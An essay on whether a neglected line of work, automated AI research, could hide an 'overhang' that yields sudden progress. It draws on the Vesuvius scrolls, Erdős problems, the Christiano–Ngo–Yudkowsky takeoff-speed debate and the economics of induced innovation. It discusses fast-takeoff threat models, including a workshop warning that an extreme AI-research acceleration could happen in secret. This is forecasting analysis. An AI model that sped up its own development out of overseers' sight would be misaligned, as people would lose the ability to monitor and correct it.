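# Neglected Research and Hidden Overhangs in AI Self-Improvement

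## What a hidden overhang is and how one could arise

In AI, an overhang is the gap between what people have built and what they could soon build with the computing power, data and ideas they already have. A hidden overhang is one that the usual measures of progress do not show, because few people have tried to close or measure the gap. This matters for forecasting because researchers might have left such a gap in automating AI research itself. If so, a later shift of effort to that work could bring a burst of progress that no trend line had shown, which could in turn speed up later research.

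The Herculaneum papyri show how a gap of this sort can open and close. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls into lumps of carbon. Excavators found them in the eighteenth century, but nobody could open them without wrecking them. For two decades, Brent Seales of the University of Kentucky and a small team worked on reading the scrolls while they were still rolled up. They made the first X-ray scans, wrote software to trace the layers of papyrus, and proved that a scan can pick up the ink. Over the same years, people working on unrelated problems, such as labelling photographs, analysing video and translating text, greatly improved machine learning.

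In March 2023 Seales and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, put the scans online and offered more than $1 million in prizes. By October a 21-year-old student, Luke Farritor, had read the first whole word, "purple". In December Farritor and two other students recovered 15 columns of Greek, often getting their clearest images from a type of neural network designed for video. Most of the contest's organisers had put the chance of success below 30% (Vesuvius Challenge, 2024). According to ZDNET's *AI breakthrough enables scientists to read Roman scrolls*, Seales compared the newcomers' first three months of contributions to about ten years of human work.

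The case is a slightly less clear example of a hidden overhang than it sounds. The organisers credit Seales's twenty years of groundwork, and they also had to hire a full-time team to trace the papyrus by hand. By early 2023, only the last part of the work remained. Successful prizes like this one also get more write-ups than failed ones.

### Terms

Research effort here means people, computing power and money. *Research direction* is how that effort is divided among possible lines of work, as distinct from the total amount. The scroll prize changed the direction of research but barely changed the total, because the contestants could already train neural networks and applied that skill to papyrus. A *line of research* is a set of problems and methods that the same added effort would advance.

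A *neglected line* of research gets less effort than its returns justify. Low effort alone does not make a line neglected. Hardly any physicists work on perpetual-motion machines, but more effort would not be justified because such machines are impossible.

An *overhang* is the gap between what people have achieved and what existing computing power, data and ideas would allow after a short spell of effort. A *catch-up gain* is the unusually fast progress that follows when effort moves into a neglected line of research, before the easy ideas run out. The scroll readers went from no letters to more than 2,000 characters in nine months. Reading the rest was a harder problem. They had read about 5% of one scroll, and Vesuvius Challenge estimated that tracing all the scrolls by hand at the same cost would take hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

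An overhang is *hidden* when the usual measures of progress would look the same without it. For example, the number of words read from sealed scrolls is zero whether the task is impossible or hardly anyone has tried it. Mathematics has a better-documented example. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom began in 2023 to catalogue the questions that Paul Erdős had posed across more than a thousand papers. Bloom suspected that modern techniques, many of them unknown to Erdős, could resolve a lot of the obscure ones. At the end of October 2025, the catalogue listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them "open". But as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published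 solution and not found one. The label covered both problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve and problems that perhaps nobody had worked on in decades.

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 of the problems with that label. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. No one could have predicted from the number of open problems which thirteen these would be. Most of the 700 remained open after that attempt, so a neglected area does not necessarily contain an overhang.

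*Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to build better AI: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging results. Some definitions are broader than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into similar stages and counts any use of AI to carry out part of it as automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, includes any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and it counts designing better chips as AI research. Whether automated AI research is neglected depends on the definition. Under the broadest one it clearly isn't, because coding assistants are so widely used. A narrower part of the work, such as deciding which experiment should get the next month of computing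 time, could still get little attention.

### Other gaps that go by the same name

AI researchers have never agreed on one meaning for "overhang", and people who use the word often misunderstand each other. People also confuse three other gaps with a hidden overhang.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, points out that many more such systems would then probably follow the first almost immediately. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar effect on a smaller scale, citing a 2010 report by US presidential advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning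 problem. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. In that sense, the computers of 1988 had a vast amount of unused potential, but researchers took fifteen years to find the algorithms. Idle hardware shows that better software would have a large effect, but not how close anyone is to writing it.

**A trained model can often do more than its first users get from it.** *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as better prompts, access to a web browser, or a program that has the model make several attempts and picks the best. Most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase.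 Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one example of untapped ability, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, started giving Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, but did better when they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. By 4 January they had a solution to one problem, and nobody could find that solution in earlier work.

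In this case, a finished model already has the ability, and a patient user may find it in an afternoon. A hidden overhang, by contrast, requires research that nobody has done. The distinction isn't sharp, because working out how to prompt and equip models is itself a line of research and could be a neglected one.

**Abilities that users have not adopted.** OpenAI has popularised a different sense of "capability overhang". *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Among people who actively used the paid business version of ChatGPT, 19% had never tried its data-analysis feature. This gap may matter a lot to an economy, but researchers already know about the feature because they built and tested it. Closing the gap takes user training and habit.

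### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a burst of progress from automated AI research runs as follows.

1. Incentives such as money, prestige and habit steer what researchers work on.
2. Those incentives leave some valuable lines of research with too few people on them.
3. Automated AI research, or some part of it, is one of those lines.
4. If effort shifted into it, gains would come fast.
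5. Those gains would speed up further AI research.

The argument needs all five, so it can fail at any step. Suppose someone gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it. The whole chain would then have about a one-in-three chance. (The 80% is only for illustration.)

Few people would dispute premise 1. Economists explain its commercial side with the theory of *induced innovation*, in which prices, scarcity and market size influence which inventions people make.

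An old objection to Premise 2 is that if a line of work promised outsized gains, many people should already be working on it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates this with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would willingly spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so even if bullet speed jumped, buyers would not suddenly get much more for their money. This reasoning is sound if the manufacturers know about the threshold. A hidden overhang is a case where they don't. AI Impacts concedes in a footnote that a measure nobody is trying to improve can leap when somebody takes an interest, and gives the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns in the world as an example. It finds such leaps uninteresting because it thinks the number would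 have grown steadily if anyone had cared about the unicorns. The disagreement is therefore about whether something can be very valuable while almost nobody works on it.

Premise 3 is the most disputed of the five because the leading AI companies openly aim to automate AI research, which makes it hard to call the goal neglected. OpenAI has set itself a target date of March 2028 for a true automated researcher. Anyone who defends the premise will probably have to rely on the words "or some part of it". Chan and colleagues give a little support to this narrower claim by noting that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering and mostly leave out coming up with research ideas and choosing among them. But this is only evidence of a gap in measurement, since a laboratory could be putting great effort into the untested stages without publishing benchmarks for them.

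The historical record provides some evidence against premise 4. The AI Impacts blog post *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid catch-up followed. The search found only one near-match, the land speed record. The record stalled in 1939 as war drew industry elsewhere, and it moved little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid gains followed, though they still fell slightly short of the pre-war trend. But the search covered only technologies whose progress had been charted, and a line of research that almost nobody has worked on or measured would rarely have a graph. The result is therefore strong evidence against expecting catch-up after a pause in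 a well-tracked field, but weaker evidence against hidden overhangs. It also fits the wider finding that *discontinuities*, jumps that put a measure many years ahead of its earlier trend, are rare.

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, makes the boldest claim on the other side in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain than today's language models do. Once it does anything impressive, he guesses, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks humans in essentially every domain. He puts the effort in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, at millions of person-years. His main evidence is the human cortex, which shows that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists. He concedes that breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare where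 the profits would be extreme, and gives wheels on suitcases as one of the few examples. But he also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the cortex's algorithm without success. His scenario is missing an idea more than effort, so by the definition above there would be no overhang until somebody had the idea.

Premise 5 is that a catch-up gain in this one line of research would feed back into AI research as a whole. The strength of that feedback would depend partly on the *returns to research*, which economists write as *r*. This is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Byrnes's scenario doesn't rely on this premise, since he thinks a sudden leap needs no self-improvement.

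The five premises do not determine whether outsiders would see a burst coming. If a company secretly invested heavily in automated AI research, premise 3 would be false, because the line would not be neglected, but the public would be just as surprised. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement at their workshop, which included researchers from the leading AI companies, that an extreme acceleration is possible. They warn that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. The participants disagreed about how likely such an acceleration is. Because their forecasts rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, new data on automation might not resolve the disagreement, even if the companies published it.

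## Does building AI to be useful rule out overlooked gains?

The objection that people seldom leave large gains uncollected can be made about AI specifically. Companies build AI systems to be useful, so if a simple change would make a system far more useful, somebody should make it early, and such changes should not pile up. AI safety researchers examined this objection in a debate that started with a discussion of chimpanzees.

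Animals had been evolving better brains for roughly 500 million years when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split, about seven million years ago. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, takes this as a sign that AI could also go from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful within a few hours to a few years. Forecasters call such a leap a *fast takeoff*.

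Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a *slow takeoff* was more likely than a fast one. He defined slow as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

### Christiano's argument

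Christiano had to explain why the chimpanzee case doesn't carry over to AI. His explanation comes down to five steps.

1. Evolution selected chimpanzees for reproductive success, which had little to do with making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. When selection ignores a trait, simple changes that would greatly improve it can go unmade for a long time.
3. The rapid rise of humans may therefore show only that selection began to favour abilities it had previously ignored.
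4. People select AI systems for usefulness, and will go on doing so.
5. They will therefore pick up simple changes that add usefulness as these come within reach, and usefulness will rise fairly smoothly.

Step 1 can look odd, since culture has plainly helped humans to multiply. Christiano answers that evolution can't select traits in advance for how they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, and an individual gains almost nothing by passing knowledge on to the next generation, however much the group gains.

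Christiano thinks overhangs form in traits nobody is trying to improve, and that such traits change rapidly all the time. Alexander calls the chimpanzees' unused potential an "overhang" and compares it to that of a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company designs better and better products but sells almost none until the chief executive notices and hires some salespeople. Sales then jump to millions overnight. Only a chief executive oddly indifferent to profit could make that mistake for years, and Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to be indifferent to anything that would improve their product tenfold.

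The argument therefore rules out a hidden overhang in automated AI research only if step 4 holds for that work in particular. Christiano came close to agreeing with this. In a Discord debate with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, reported in *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, he accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. He instead expected AI research to be automated gradually, with companies such as Google eventually spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

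### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, answered Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would make them much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. He warned that both claims were hard to pin down.

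Ngo weighed three explanations for why no other species has anything close to human language or teaching. Ngo gave 45% to the one that fits Christiano's view, that evolution doesn't select directly for such skills. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and speakers may lie, so an individual who is slightly better at it may gain little. Ngo gave 15% to the idea that the skills are too complex for an animal without near-human abilities to acquire.

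The remaining 40% went to the idea that culture isn't much use until an animal's other abilities are good. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) copying attempts, so raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles its survival from 10 attempts to 20. A small improvement in memory could then make culture suddenly worth having, and selecting for culture from the start would not have made the change more gradual. If AI is like this, its usefulness could jump even though everybody was trying to increase it. There would be no overhang in that case, because no easy gain had been overlooked.

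The claim about human developers matters more here because it comes close to contradicting premise 2 of the case for a hidden overhang, that incentives leave some valuable lines of research with too few people. Ngo thought that a whole field could miss a simple idea for years, either because nobody thinks of it or because the academic mainstream dismisses it, as AI researchers once dismissed neural networks. As a test, he asked whether anyone would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing a single example of it, and he suspected not. Unlike evolution, people can look at humans to see which abilities an AI needs, but they have made little progress in working out how human intelligence produces those abilities.

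His claim covers *all* simple yet powerful changes, pursued continually, so one missed idea would make it false. His 30% therefore doesn't imply a 70% chance of an important hidden overhang. A commenter multiplied the two figures, concluded that Christiano had only a 15% chance of being right, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Multiplying them treats the two claims as independent, but Ngo thought they were closely tied. He replied that each layer of sub-argument left him less confident that he was still arguing about the right thing.

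### Why AI could differ from other technologies

Ngo expected Christiano to cite AI Impacts' finding that jumps in technological progress are rare. Ngo answered that modern AI is unusual because people choose the general design and the training method, but an automatic process, the optimiser, sets the details by adjusting the network's internal numbers until the network scores well. He drew three conclusions from this.

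Computing power has been growing exponentially. An insight and extra computing power may be *substitutes*, in which case the insight matters less as computing grows, or *complements*, in which case it matters more. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a new method is worth a fixed 20 units of computing. It triples the effective total of a laboratory that has 10 units, but adds only 2% for one that has 1,000. If the method instead triples what every unit can do, the small laboratory gains the equivalent of 20 units and the large one gains 2,000. Ngo's best guess, which he held loosely, was that AI had moved from substitutes towards complements as researchers stopped building specialist knowledge into their programs and relied more on general methods that use computing power. If so, an insight that arrives late produces a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

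How much bigger the gain from a late discovery looks depends on the measure. In the example, performance triples in both laboratories, so the early and late discoveries look equally large on a graph of percentage growth. The late discovery would put the field further ahead of its trend only if the multiplier grew with scale, which happens when a new method benefits more from additional computing than the old one does. Ngo thought the best comparisons for AI would be other fields that rely directly on something that keeps getting exponentially cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

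Another consequence is that AI developers understand their own product in less detail than other engineers do. They can't read most of what a trained network has learned, and they don't have a good account of how the optimiser changes it. Their intuitions about which broad ideas will help are therefore only loosely connected to what makes the network work. Ngo concluded that they are more likely to miss an important idea.

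Finally, developers may know what ability they want but be unable to specify it to the optimiser, which Ngo called *capabilities misspecification*. Good feedback may be hard to get, or a suitable training environment may be hard to build. Developers might then train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, as they did with the language model GPT-3. In that case people could aim at usefulness and still repeat evolution's mistake. This reason is the most relevant to automated AI research. A program can check within minutes whether code runs, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Developers who train on the first kind of task could unintentionally neglect the second kind.

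Christiano had already considered the possibility that a single training run might ignore an ability and then suddenly begin to reward it. He agreed that this often happens, but not to the machine learning community as a whole. Ngo found that plausible as a description of the past but expected the problem to grow as systems became more general. In a footnote he added, in Christiano's favour, that people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks. The AI can therefore be useful without being good at every part of a job, whereas an animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to do. By that reasoning, an AI that was poor at choosing research questions would still be valuable to a laboratory whose staff chose them, but the laboratory would have less incentive to fix that weakness.

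### Shah's rejoinder

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who sided with Christiano, objected in the comments on Ngo's post. Ngo had described Christiano as holding that evolution was "dumb in certain ways", and had suggested that humans are dumb in comparable ways. Shah replied that the argument was "that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". In his view, what is selected for matters, rather than how skilled the selector is. Even if people were as bad at optimising as evolution, he would expect smooth progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by usefulness.

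Shah illustrated this with an imaginary version of himself who wants to be a great physicist. After years of studying physics, he takes up abstract algebra because he needs it for general relativity, and his training helps him learn it much faster than most beginners. A graph of his algebra ability would show a sudden jump, while a graph of his physics ability would not. Shah thought it would be wrong to call the late start an oversight, since he had never been trying to learn algebra. Similarly, he doubted that a monkey with a mutation for a little proto-culture would have had more children.

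Ngo answered that culture eventually helps a species enormously, so one can describe evolution either as not optimizing for culture or as optimizing poorly for reproductive success. He also thought that people were clever enough to find simple improvements when they looked in the right direction, but that they would spend long periods looking in the wrong one while an overhang built up. Shah said he would find this much more believable if Ngo could show that people were not selecting AI systems for intelligence or for something like proto-culture.

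Shah is right that a jump in one ability doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The physicist in his example neglected nothing, because studying algebra earlier would have been less useful than the physics he did instead. But the example is less reassuring about AI research than about physics. A company that sells coding assistants could reasonably put off training them to choose research questions, as the physicist did with algebra. Once the company turned to it, its models' research ability could still shoot up, just as fast as if the delay had been a mistake, and outsiders who tracked only coding would not have expected it.

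*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a separate objection, that selecting directly for a trait might make sudden jumps in it more likely. A process that always moves in the direction of greatest improvement should run into steep rises more often than one that moves at random. This may well be true of a single training run, but it does not suggest a backlog of overlooked gains, because such a process climbs each steep rise soon after reaching it.

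### Crowded and uncrowded fields

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, a case that turned Ngo's question into one about how many people work on a problem. This new system had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, an efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed about four times as much play to match it.

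Both systems plan by predicting what will happen next in a game. MuZero's developers trained its predictions on a few summary numbers, such as the score. EfficientZero's developers also compared the predicted next state of the game with the actual one, so the system had hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Beth Barnes, who took part in the discussion, called this a "super obvious thing to do" and wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it, since people were talking about it around 2018.

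Yudkowsky first took the result as evidence against Christiano, but Christiano was not very surprised by it. He expects steady progress on problems that many people are working hard on, and many people to work on problems that are worth a lot of money. Few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play, and the task had hardly any commercial value. Much of the gain came from combining MuZero's planning with a better way of making predictions that an academic group had already published. Christiano gave a similar account of DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. His best guess was that they had ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which he thought was possible because so little effort had gone into Go before a large laboratory took over from individual programmers.

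In both cases, Christiano accepted that new work in an uncrowded field can bring a large, quick gain. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive step towards very powerful AI might also come from an area that few people had worked on since the last prototype. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on that step coming from the mainstream, and Christiano said that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". Christiano thought that anything close to AI that could transform the world would already be attracting at least a thousand times as much effort as EfficientZero's area. He said that a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area would count against his view.

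The argument then moved to what counts as a field. One commenter noted that heavier-than-air flight was arguably uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was somewhat crowded. After any breakthrough, a defender of Christiano could define the field narrowly, as just the winning method, and call it uncrowded. Another commenter replied that progress should be more uneven in narrower fields, so Christiano's view can survive this objection if one defines the field in advance. By this standard, automated AI research as a whole is crowded, though a part of it, such as choosing experiments, might not be. But a jump in one part would speed up the whole only if that part had been holding the rest back.

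Christiano also argued that new methods usually start out worse than the ones they overtake, and that if the stakes are high, investors notice them well before they catch up. Early cars, for instance, were poor for a long time before they replaced horses. A critic drew the opposite lesson from cars, saying that they attracted less money while they were worse than horses, which left more room for rapid improvement once the money arrived. Both could be right about cars. They disagree about whether investors move before the new method pulls ahead or only afterwards, which can vary by technology.

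### What developers select for, and how long oversights last

Step 4 of Christiano's argument is a claim about what companies do, so evidence about companies could settle it. Developers optimise for test scores, user ratings and revenue because they can't optimise for usefulness directly, and each of these measures rewards some kinds of usefulness more than others. For automated AI research, the relevant evidence is whether companies train their models to choose questions and judge results, or train them to write code and hope that the other research skills follow. If companies were already spending heavily on research skills that bring in no revenue yet, that would support Christiano's position, because he expects high stakes to attract such speculative investment.

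How long simple ideas go unused also matters. Suppose that insights and computing power are complements, and that computing power doubles every year. A laboratory that overlooks an idea for six months then applies it to about 1.4 times as much computing power as it would have at the start, and one that overlooks it for six years applies it to 64 times as much. The idea behind EfficientZero went unused for about three years after people began to discuss it, but it concerned a task with almost no money at stake, which is where Christiano would expect the longest delays. A similar delay in something that the leading laboratories badly wanted would be much stronger evidence for Ngo's view.

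## How prices and market size steer invention

Christiano expects AI companies to put effort wherever it adds the most usefulness. Economists study when businesses do this through the theory of induced innovation. That theory is the main support for the claim that incentives steer research, which is premise 1 of the case for a hidden overhang. It also helps show whether an AI company would be likely to overlook automating its own research.

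### Saving on whatever has become expensive

The economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of *factors of production*, such as labour, machinery and land, is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He meant inventions that use less of whatever has become relatively expensive. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, traces the theory to this passage. Hicks thought European inventors had concentrated on saving labour because capital had been growing faster than the workforce for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive. In 1962 the historian John Habakkuk similarly argued that cheap land drew Americans into farming, so manufacturers had to pay high wages and looked for machines that needed fewer workers. Critics replied that capital was expensive in America too.

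A simple objection to Hicks, usually associated with the economist W. E. G. Salter, is that businesses want to cut their total costs and don't care which costs fall. Even after wages double, a method that saves $100 of coal is worth exactly as much as one that saves $100 of wages. On this argument, expensive labour gives businesses no reason to look for labour-saving methods over others.

Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson, and the pair Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps developed models in the 1960s that suggest an answer. In the version that Acemoglu sets out, firms do try to cut total cost, as fast as they can. If labour makes up a share *s* of costs, the rate at which costs fall is

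*R* = *s* × *g*(labour) + (1 − *s*) × *g*(capital),

where each *g* is the yearly improvement in what a unit of that factor can do. Firms face a trade-off, because faster improvement in one means slower improvement in the other. Suppose a factory spends $70 of every $100 on labour and $30 on machinery. A method that needs 2% less labour saves $1.40, and one that needs 2% less machinery saves $0.60. A manager who cares only about the total will still choose to save labour. But if engineers could save 6% of the machinery for the same effort, that would be worth $1.80, and the manager should choose it instead. What matters is therefore how much of the budget a factor takes up and how easy it is to save, rather than its price alone.

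The long-run outcome in these models depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio in which they use two factors when the relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below one, firms find it hard to replace one factor with the other. Drandakis and Phelps showed that in this case a high labour share leads to inventions that make labour more productive, and these bring the labour share back down. If σ is above one, the same inventions raise the labour share further.

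Acemoglu points out a serious weakness in this approach, which is that firms in the models cut costs as fast as possible at each moment, whereas real firms try to maximise profits over time. The theorists couldn't easily fix this, because a firm that doubled its workers, its machines and the productivity of both would quadruple its output. At given prices it could always profit by growing, so a competitive market could never reach equilibrium. The models also left out people who did research for a living or earned money from an invention.

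### Two sectors competing for scientists

From 1998 onwards, Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, rebuilt the theory around inventors who sell what they invent. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) presents a version with two sectors. Each has its own workforce, *L*₁ or *L*₂, and its own range of machine designs, *N*₁ or *N*₂, which represents how advanced its technology is. A fixed number of scientists divide themselves between the sectors, each going wherever a new design will earn more. Because the total number of scientists never changes, the model is only about the direction of research.

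The profit from a new design rises with the price of the goods it helps to make and with the number of workers who could use it. Acemoglu calls these the *price effect* and the *market-size effect*. Hicks and the theorists of the 1960s had considered only prices. Acemoglu (2002) explains in *Directed Technical Change* that the price effect encourages inventions for scarce factors, while the market-size effect encourages inventions for abundant ones.

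Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the workforce in sector 2 doubles. A new machine there has twice as many potential users, but the sector also produces more, which lowers the price of its goods. The profit from inventing for sector 2, relative to sector 1, is multiplied by 2 × 2^(−1/σ). If σ is 2, the fall in price removes about 30% of the doubled profit, leaving inventors with about 1.4 times their original incentive to work on sector 2. If σ is 0.5, it removes three quarters, leaving them with half their original incentive. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel.

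Inventors who turn away from a growing sector can still raise demand for it. Imagine a bakery in which each baker can tend only so many ovens. If ovens become plentiful, a gadget that lets each baker work faster is worth much more than another improvement to the ovens. But faster bakers can tend more ovens, so the gadget also makes ovens more valuable. Acemoglu found that in his model, whether σ is above or below one, inventors respond to an abundant factor in a way that raises demand for it relative to the scarce one.

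### How a head start can last

Scientists also build on earlier work in their own sector, which Acemoglu calls *path dependence*. He measures it with a number δ between zero and one. If the two sectors are otherwise alike, the ratio of new designs per scientist in sector 1 to new designs per scientist in sector 2 is (*N*₁/*N*₂)^δ, so a head start makes no difference when δ is zero.

Suppose sector 1 has 1,000 designs, sector 2 has 100, and δ is 0.5. A scientist in sector 1 then produces √10, or about 3.2, times as many new designs as one in sector 2. But goods from sector 1, the more advanced sector, are cheaper, so each new design there earns less. In the model, a design for sector 2 earns 10^(1/σ) times as much as one for sector 1.

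- If σ is 1.25, a design for sector 2 earns 6.3 times as much. Scientists there produce fewer designs but earn about twice as much overall, so they move into sector 2 and the gap closes.
- If σ is 5, buyers switch easily between the two kinds of goods, and a design for sector 2 earns only 1.6 times as much. Scientists earn about twice as much in sector 1, so they stay there and the gap widens.

The threshold is δ = 1/σ, which here means σ = 2. When σ is higher than that, only one of the two technologies advances in the long run. In the one-period version of the model, scientists can crowd into either sector, including the one that is worse for society. So a line of research can get little effort simply because it started late, even when the alternative has poorer prospects.

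Acemoglu's estimates suggest that lock-in this strong is not the usual case. He compared how inventors divided their patents between automation and other technologies in countries whose workforces were ageing at different speeds. His main estimates were a δ of 0.23 and a σ of 1.7. With those values, a tenfold head start makes scientists in the leading sector about 1.7 times as productive, but a design for the lagging sector earns almost four times as much. For clean and conventional car technology, he estimated a δ of 0.19 and a σ of 2.7, which also favours the lagging sector. But some of his alternative methods gave noticeably stronger path dependence, and these estimates come from broad categories of invention. Two rival ways to train a neural network may be much closer substitutes than two kinds of industrial machine, which would make lock-in more likely.

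### How strongly inventors respond

A company with a better drug will sell more of it, so comparing sales with inventions can't show which caused which. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using changes in market size that came from the ageing of the US population, which doesn't depend on progress in pharmacology. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug and held that pattern fixed. They then calculated how each category's potential market changed as the baby boomers aged, and compared this with the new drugs that US regulators approved.

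Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for a category of drugs grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4%. Other data suggested that the same growth went with about a 4% increase in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the money that companies could make. Acemoglu and Linn note that the additional drugs may have been less effective than the average one. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, a later study of drug launches worldwide, gives a much lower estimate, with a 10% larger potential market leading to 2.5% more new treatments.

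**Energy.** Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors produced more energy technology when energy prices were higher and when they had better existing knowledge to build on. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports that across 11 technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more patenting, with more than half of the response coming within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same figure, 3.4%, using data from 18 wealthy countries over 30 years.

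Some fields moved much faster than the average. Inventors applied for 10 US solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis. The increase shows that researchers can change direction quickly once the rewards change. They hadn't necessarily neglected solar power before, since oil was cheap in 1972 and the small amount of effort may have been about right for the prices of the time.

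Patenting in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that patenting fell because the best ideas were running out, and he found that later inventors were less likely to cite the newer patents.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012) found that a 10% higher fuel price went with about 10% more patents for "clean" car technology (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and 6% fewer for "dirty" technology (internal combustion). The study followed about 3,400 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, and counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. It could compare firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year because fuel taxes differ between countries and firms expected to sell in different countries.

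They also found path dependence. A firm with 10% more past clean patents went on to produce about 3% more new clean ones, and a firm with 10% more past dirty patents produced about 5.6% more new dirty ones. In their simulations, clean technology caught up slowly because the industry had much more dirty technology to build on. At 2005 fuel prices, the stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices brought the date forward to 2020. Path dependence held clean technology back at first, but it strengthened the effect of the price rise once effort had shifted toward clean technology. The version published in 2016 reports the same overall pattern.

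These studies give premise 1 solid support, though they rely heavily on counts of patents and approved drugs, which are a poor measure of how good each invention was. Inventors can also respond by changing what they work on, without much change in the total amount of invention. According to research that Acemoglu and Linn describe, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears, an American retailer, became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices rose, air conditioners became much more efficient but hardly any cheaper.

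This evidence doesn't show whether inventors were working on the right things to begin with. A 3.5% response to a 10% price rise could come from an industry that was already dividing its effort well or from one that had been dividing it badly for decades. Inventors also need existing knowledge to build on. Clancy, in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, points out that the successful covid-19 vaccines rested on decades of basic research, and that the US aircraft industry met its wartime targets largely by adopting production methods from other industries. A sudden need can lead inventors to turn existing knowledge into products quickly, which is what closing an overhang requires, but it can't immediately produce the science they lack.

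### An AI laboratory's researchers and chips

An AI laboratory's two main research inputs are skilled people, who are scarce and expensive, and computing power, which has been growing fast. By Hicks's reasoning, the laboratory should look for ways to save on people. In the later theory, the answer depends on how well computing power can substitute for them.

Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows tenfold while its research staff stays the same. The laboratory could try to make each researcher more productive, for example with tools that write code and find bugs. Or it could try to get more research value out of each chip, for example with training methods that keep improving with more computing power.

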